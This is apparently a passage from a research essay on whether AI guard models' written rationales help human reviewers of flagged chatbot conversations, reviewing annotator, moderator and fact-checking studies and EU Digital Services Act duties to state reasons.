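Correct rationales can also hide an unacceptable basis for decisions. Suppose a classifier is more likely to flag messages in one dialect, but always cites a real rule violation when it does. Each block might be justified, even though the same violations are allowed in other dialects. Rewriting the same messages in another dialect and comparing the verdicts would reveal this bias, which would never show in rationales read one at a time.

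## Do rationales help the people who review flagged conversations?

Rationales that point to specific words have the clearest benefit for reviewers. Copying out evidence has made annotators more accurate, and seeing marked words has made moderators slightly faster. Free-form rationales have a weaker record, partly because they can persuade readers to accept a wrong verdict. Nearly all of this evidence comes from studies of web pages, single posts and single sentences. No published experiment seems to have tested whether rationales help people review flagged chatbot conversations.

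The survey *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) says the main purpose of explanations for moderators is to make decisions faster, more accurate and more consistent. Reviewers also have to overturn wrong verdicts. In *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), a benchmark for business agents, two people checked 60 cases that automatic judges had labelled "ungrounded". One confirmed 32 of the labels and the other confirmed 30. Reviewers who accepted every label would have decided quickly and always agreed with each other, but they would have been wrong in about half of these cases.

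Some studies only collect people's opinions of the explanations. *Revealing Hidden Mechanisms of Cross-Country Content Moderation with Natural Language Processing* (2025) had people rate 225 model-written explanations for fluency and helpfulness. Such ratings don't measure whether the explanations would improve anyone's decisions.

### Does giving a reason make annotators more accurate?

Kutlu, McDonnell and colleagues (2020), in *Annotator Rationales for Labeling Tasks in Crowdsourcing*, asked crowd-workers whether 700 web pages were relevant to a search. In one version of the task, workers only rated the page, while in the other they also had to copy two or three sentences from it to support their rating. Workers gave each page five ratings in each version. Fleiss' kappa measures agreement among more than two people.

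| Task | Single worker correct | Majority of five correct | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating only | 65% | 84% | 0.61 |
| Rating and excerpt | 80% | 92% | 0.79 |

Accuracy improved even though nobody used the excerpts to select or correct these ratings. Experienced workers averaged 29 seconds with an excerpt and 27 without.

The size of the improvement is less certain, because the figures seem inconsistent. A kappa of 0.61 means pairs of workers agreed on roughly 80% of pages. If they agreed that often but were right only 65% of the time, they must mostly have made the same mistakes, so a majority vote could not have raised accuracy to 84%.

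Requiring excerpts may have helped mainly by discouraging careless answers. Workers who only gave a rating did little better than the 54% accuracy they would have achieved by calling every page relevant. Both versions of the task also paid the same, and Kutlu and colleagues note that some workers may have avoided the one that looked slower. Psychologists or trained counsellors would probably benefit less from having to copy an excerpt.

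The results for free-form reasons are less encouraging. Kutlu and colleagues describe an experiment by Drapeau and colleagues in which workers justified their answers, then reconsidered them after reading an opposing argument. Accuracy generally rose, but spending the same money on more annotators raised it further. In another experiment, Chang and colleagues found that asking for justifications did not by itself make image labels more accurate. So it is unclear whether writing reasons improved the labels in ProsocialDialog, which has no comparison group labeled without them.

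An excerpt also supports an "unsafe" label better than a "safe" one, because a single message can prove that a conversation contains a threat but not that it contains none. Kutlu and colleagues had the same problem with pages judged irrelevant, since a relevant passage could always be elsewhere on the page.

### Do reasons settle disagreements?

Kutlu and colleagues also had four reviewers check each first worker's rating and excerpt. The first workers rated 78% of the pages correctly, and the final ratings were correct for 96%. The reviewers corrected 82% of the errors without adding any. The 96% and 82% figures evidently describe the combined vote, since one worker and one reviewer together reached only 85% accuracy. No reviewers saw the rating without the excerpt, so the experiment doesn't show how much the excerpt contributed.

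Individual cases show how rationales could help. One worker rated a page irrelevant to a search for dogs to adopt, but copied a passage offering dogs for adoption, so the reviewer could tell that the rating was a slip. In another case, a reviewer lowered a rating because the dog rescue was in Australia and the person searching was probably American. The instructions hadn't mentioned a country, so this disagreement revealed a gap in them. The conflicting labels alone would not have distinguished the slip from the gap in the instructions.

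Disagreements about chatbot conversations can also have different causes. In *When Pleasing the User Compromises Care* (2026), two medical trainees looked for the first inappropriate turn in 60 five-turn conversations. They disagreed about 13, and in 11 of those, one trainee found an inappropriate turn and the other found none. Written reasons might show whether one trainee had missed a turn or had a different idea of good care, but the study didn't test this.

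Reviewers who see an existing label may agree with it just because it is there. In *Legal Guidance in the Wild* (2026), two reviewers checked the labels on 200 real chatbot conversations. They agreed fully on 186 and settled the other 14 by discussion. The paper warns that seeing the labels first may have anchored their judgements. A persuasive rationale next to the label could strengthen this effect.

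### Do explanations make moderators faster?

The best evidence on professional moderators comes from *Explainability and Hate Speech* (Calabrese, Neves and colleagues, 2024), in which 25 Snapchat moderators each judged 2,400 posts, 800 in each of three conditions. In the first, moderators saw only the post. In the second, they also saw a generic explanation, the policy rule that the post supposedly broke. In the third, they saw a structured explanation, which marked words in the post and labelled them, for example as the target or as a dehumanising comparison.

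| Explanation | Average change in time per post | Moderators who got faster | Moderators who got slower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | None (0.02 seconds) | 20% | 28% |
| Structured | 1.34 seconds faster | 36% | 12% |

Moderators spent an average of 18.14 seconds on a post, so the structured explanations saved 7.4% of that time. Over eight hours of continuous work, a moderator would be able to review about 125 more posts. In a survey afterwards, 84% of the moderators preferred the structured explanations. 80% said they had looked at the generic ones only when in doubt, and 12% said they had ignored them.

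Neither kind of explanation significantly changed the moderators' accuracy, including on the 10% of posts that broke no rule and the 10% that broke a rule but came with a wrong explanation. These moderators evidently didn't accept everything they were shown.

However, the explanations were better than a model could have produced at the time. Calabrese and colleagues based them on human annotations because the best available model had an F1 of only 53 out of 100. They also didn't test free-form rationales, so the 7.4% doesn't show how much time a guard model's written reasons would save.

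### When a rationale supports the wrong verdict

Wang, Hee and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating GPT-3 Generated Explanations for Hateful Content Moderation*, tested whether written explanations can mislead people. GPT-3 explained why each of 100 tweets was hateful and also why it was not. A total of 2,400 crowd-workers then rated the tweets from 1 (not hateful) to 5 (hateful), with different people seeing different explanations. The table shows the average ratings for the simplest prompt:

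| Explanation shown | Non-hateful tweets | Hateful tweets |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.16 | 3.96 |
| Why the tweet is hateful | 3.64 | 3.94 |
| Why the tweet is not hateful | 2.73 | 3.57 |
| Both | 3.14 | 3.97 |

An explanation for the wrong side moved the average by about 0.4 to 0.5 points. Explanations for both sides left the average almost unchanged, although some individual tweets still got different labels.

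Wang and colleagues also report that the explanations led people to misclassify roughly 20% of tweets. This figure is less reliable because it counts every tweet whose label differed from the one given by people who saw no explanation. Only three people rated each tweet in each condition, so some labels would have differed anyway, and some of the differences may have been corrections.

The professional moderators coped better with wrong explanations than these crowd-workers did. This could be because the moderators knew their policy well, or because they saw marked words instead of an argument.

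Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, separated evidence from argument more directly. Participants checked facts in sentences written by Google's Gemini. An AI assistant searched the web, picked out quotations, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict. The researchers compared ten groups of about 72 people each on 280 sentences the assistant was unsure about. One group worked without help, and the other nine saw different parts of the assistant's output.

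When people saw only the search results and quotations, their accuracy rose from 71.3% without help to 79.3% if the assistant's hidden verdict was right. If it was wrong, their accuracy was 64.0%, not significantly different from 61.5% without help. Adding the reasoning and the verdict raised accuracy to 86% when the assistant was right, but lowered it below the unassisted level when the assistant was wrong. The full output didn't significantly improve accuracy overall. Showing people arguments for both verdicts neither helped nor harmed them.

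The quotations also stopped helping as people gained practice. When Jain and colleagues returned to the same pool of people, unassisted accuracy on the full set of sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. The full output with a confidence score made people less accurate than they were without assistance.

These results matter for safety reviews because operators often send reviewers the cases that are difficult for a classifier. Rationales are more likely to be wrong in those cases, so it may be safer to show reviewers the evidence before the verdict and the argument for it. But judging a conversation is different from checking a fact, because people may agree that the quoted words are accurate and still disagree about what they mean.

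### Finding the turns that matter

A moderator can read a post in a few seconds, but a conversation of 20 exchanges with 300 tokens each has about 4,500 words and takes nearly 20 minutes to read at 240 words a minute. The reviewer therefore mainly needs to find the turns that matter, and a rationale that identified them could save far more time than the 1.34 seconds saved per post.

The rationale "The user plans to trick an elderly woman into sending money" explains the verdict on the fake note to a grandmother, but doesn't identify the turns that support it. A more useful rationale would link to turn 5, the request for money and secrecy, and turn 7, the remark that she will believe the note, so the reviewer could check both.

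A rationale that points to the wrong turns could be worse than one that points to none. If the user had said at turn 7 that the note was for a bank's leaflet on fraud, a rationale that cited only turn 5 could cause the reviewer to miss the message that clears the user. The methods described earlier for locating evidence also pick out turns in many harmless conversations. A review tool could reduce this risk by also showing the strongest evidence against the flag and keeping the full transcript open.

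Reviewing product video ads is roughly analogous, since a reviewer also has to find a few faults in a longer item. In *Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide* (2026), one reviewer marked far fewer faulty scenes than a colleague when the findings of automatic judges were hidden, but nearly as many as other reviewers when the findings were visible. Extra time didn't make up for the missing findings, as reviews without them that took at least 4.1 minutes marked 35% of scenes, compared with 65% for the majority verdict on the same ads. However, reviewers who saw the findings may have accepted some wrong ones.

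People may also not finish reading a long rationale. When Wang and colleagues showed people detailed arguments for both sides, averaging 173 words, 69 of 300 participants didn't scroll to the end.

Rationales for flagged conversations can't help reviewers with unsafe conversations that the classifier misses. Two medical trainees both found failures in five of 30 conversations that an automatic judge had rated appropriate throughout. Operators also need people to read some unflagged conversations.

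Researchers could test whether rationales help by randomly assigning reviewers to see a transcript alone, a transcript with the relevant turns marked, or a marked transcript with a written rationale. The sample would need to include some wrong flags and some rationales that omit a decisive turn. The researchers could measure how long each review takes, how often reviewers agree, and how many wrong flags reviewers overturn.

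### What must a provider tell the user?

Users need reasons so that they can understand a restriction and challenge it. In the European Union, Article 17 of the Digital Services Act requires a statement of reasons when a provider restricts a user's content or account because the content is illegal or breaks the provider's terms. According to *Record Sufficiency* (2026), the statement must include:

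- the restriction and, where relevant, where it applies and for how long
- the facts and circumstances that the provider relied on
- whether the provider used automated means
- the law or contract term involved, and why the content falls under it
- how the user can challenge the decision

The duty applies to hosting services, which store information at users' request. The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists cloud storage and web hosting as examples. Online platforms, which also make users' content public, must send their statements, with personal data removed, to a public database.

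It is less clear whether the duty covers chatbots. In August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) explain in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that the designation brings duties for ChatGPT's search function, such as risk assessments and independent audits. But the designation doesn't settle whether storing users' chats makes ChatGPT a hosting service.

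The duty to give reasons also depends on the type of restriction. Article 17, as reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, covers information "provided by the recipient of the service". A chatbot's own reply doesn't obviously fit that description, so a provider that blocks one may not have to give a statement of reasons. Suspending an account over the user's messages fits the wording better, if the chatbot counts as a hosting service.

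#### Could a guard model write the statement?

A human does not have to write any of the required contents, and the duty to disclose automated means implies that software may be involved. A guard's rationale could supply the facts and explain how they break a rule. A template could add how long the restriction lasts, whether automation was used and how to appeal.

The facts "relied on" are difficult to report. If the guard flagged the conversation only because it contained the phrase "send money today", a description of the user's fraud could be true without giving the basis of the decision. If a person reviewed the conversation and suspended the account because of the fraud, the same description would give the actual basis. A provider that lets a guard decide without human review therefore has a legal reason to test whether the guard's rationales are faithful.

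The Act requires statements to be "as precise and specific as reasonably possible". Ranucci, Leijten and Graus (2026), in *Towards More Granular Reasoning*, point out that this standard has no benchmark or interpretive guidance, which leaves providers to decide how much detail to give. They cite research that found many of the written explanations in the public database to be formulaic and machine-generated. *Automated Transparency* (2024) found that 99.8% of decisions in the database cited the platform's own terms rather than the law. The database allows up to 2,000 characters to explain a violation of those terms, so platforms have room to give specific reasons.

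A guard could identify the message and explain what was wrong with it, which would give the user something to dispute. If a student's account were suspended over a message about rent, the student could reply that the story was true. With only the notice "You violated our fraud policy," the student would have to guess which message caused the suspension.

If the student complains to an online platform, Article 20 of the Act, in the text published by the Council of the European Union, requires qualified staff to supervise the decision and doesn't allow software to make it alone. The student can also take the dispute to a certified outside body, though its decision isn't binding. The staff need the conversation as well as the guard's rationale, because a persuasive rationale could lead them to repeat the guard's mistake.
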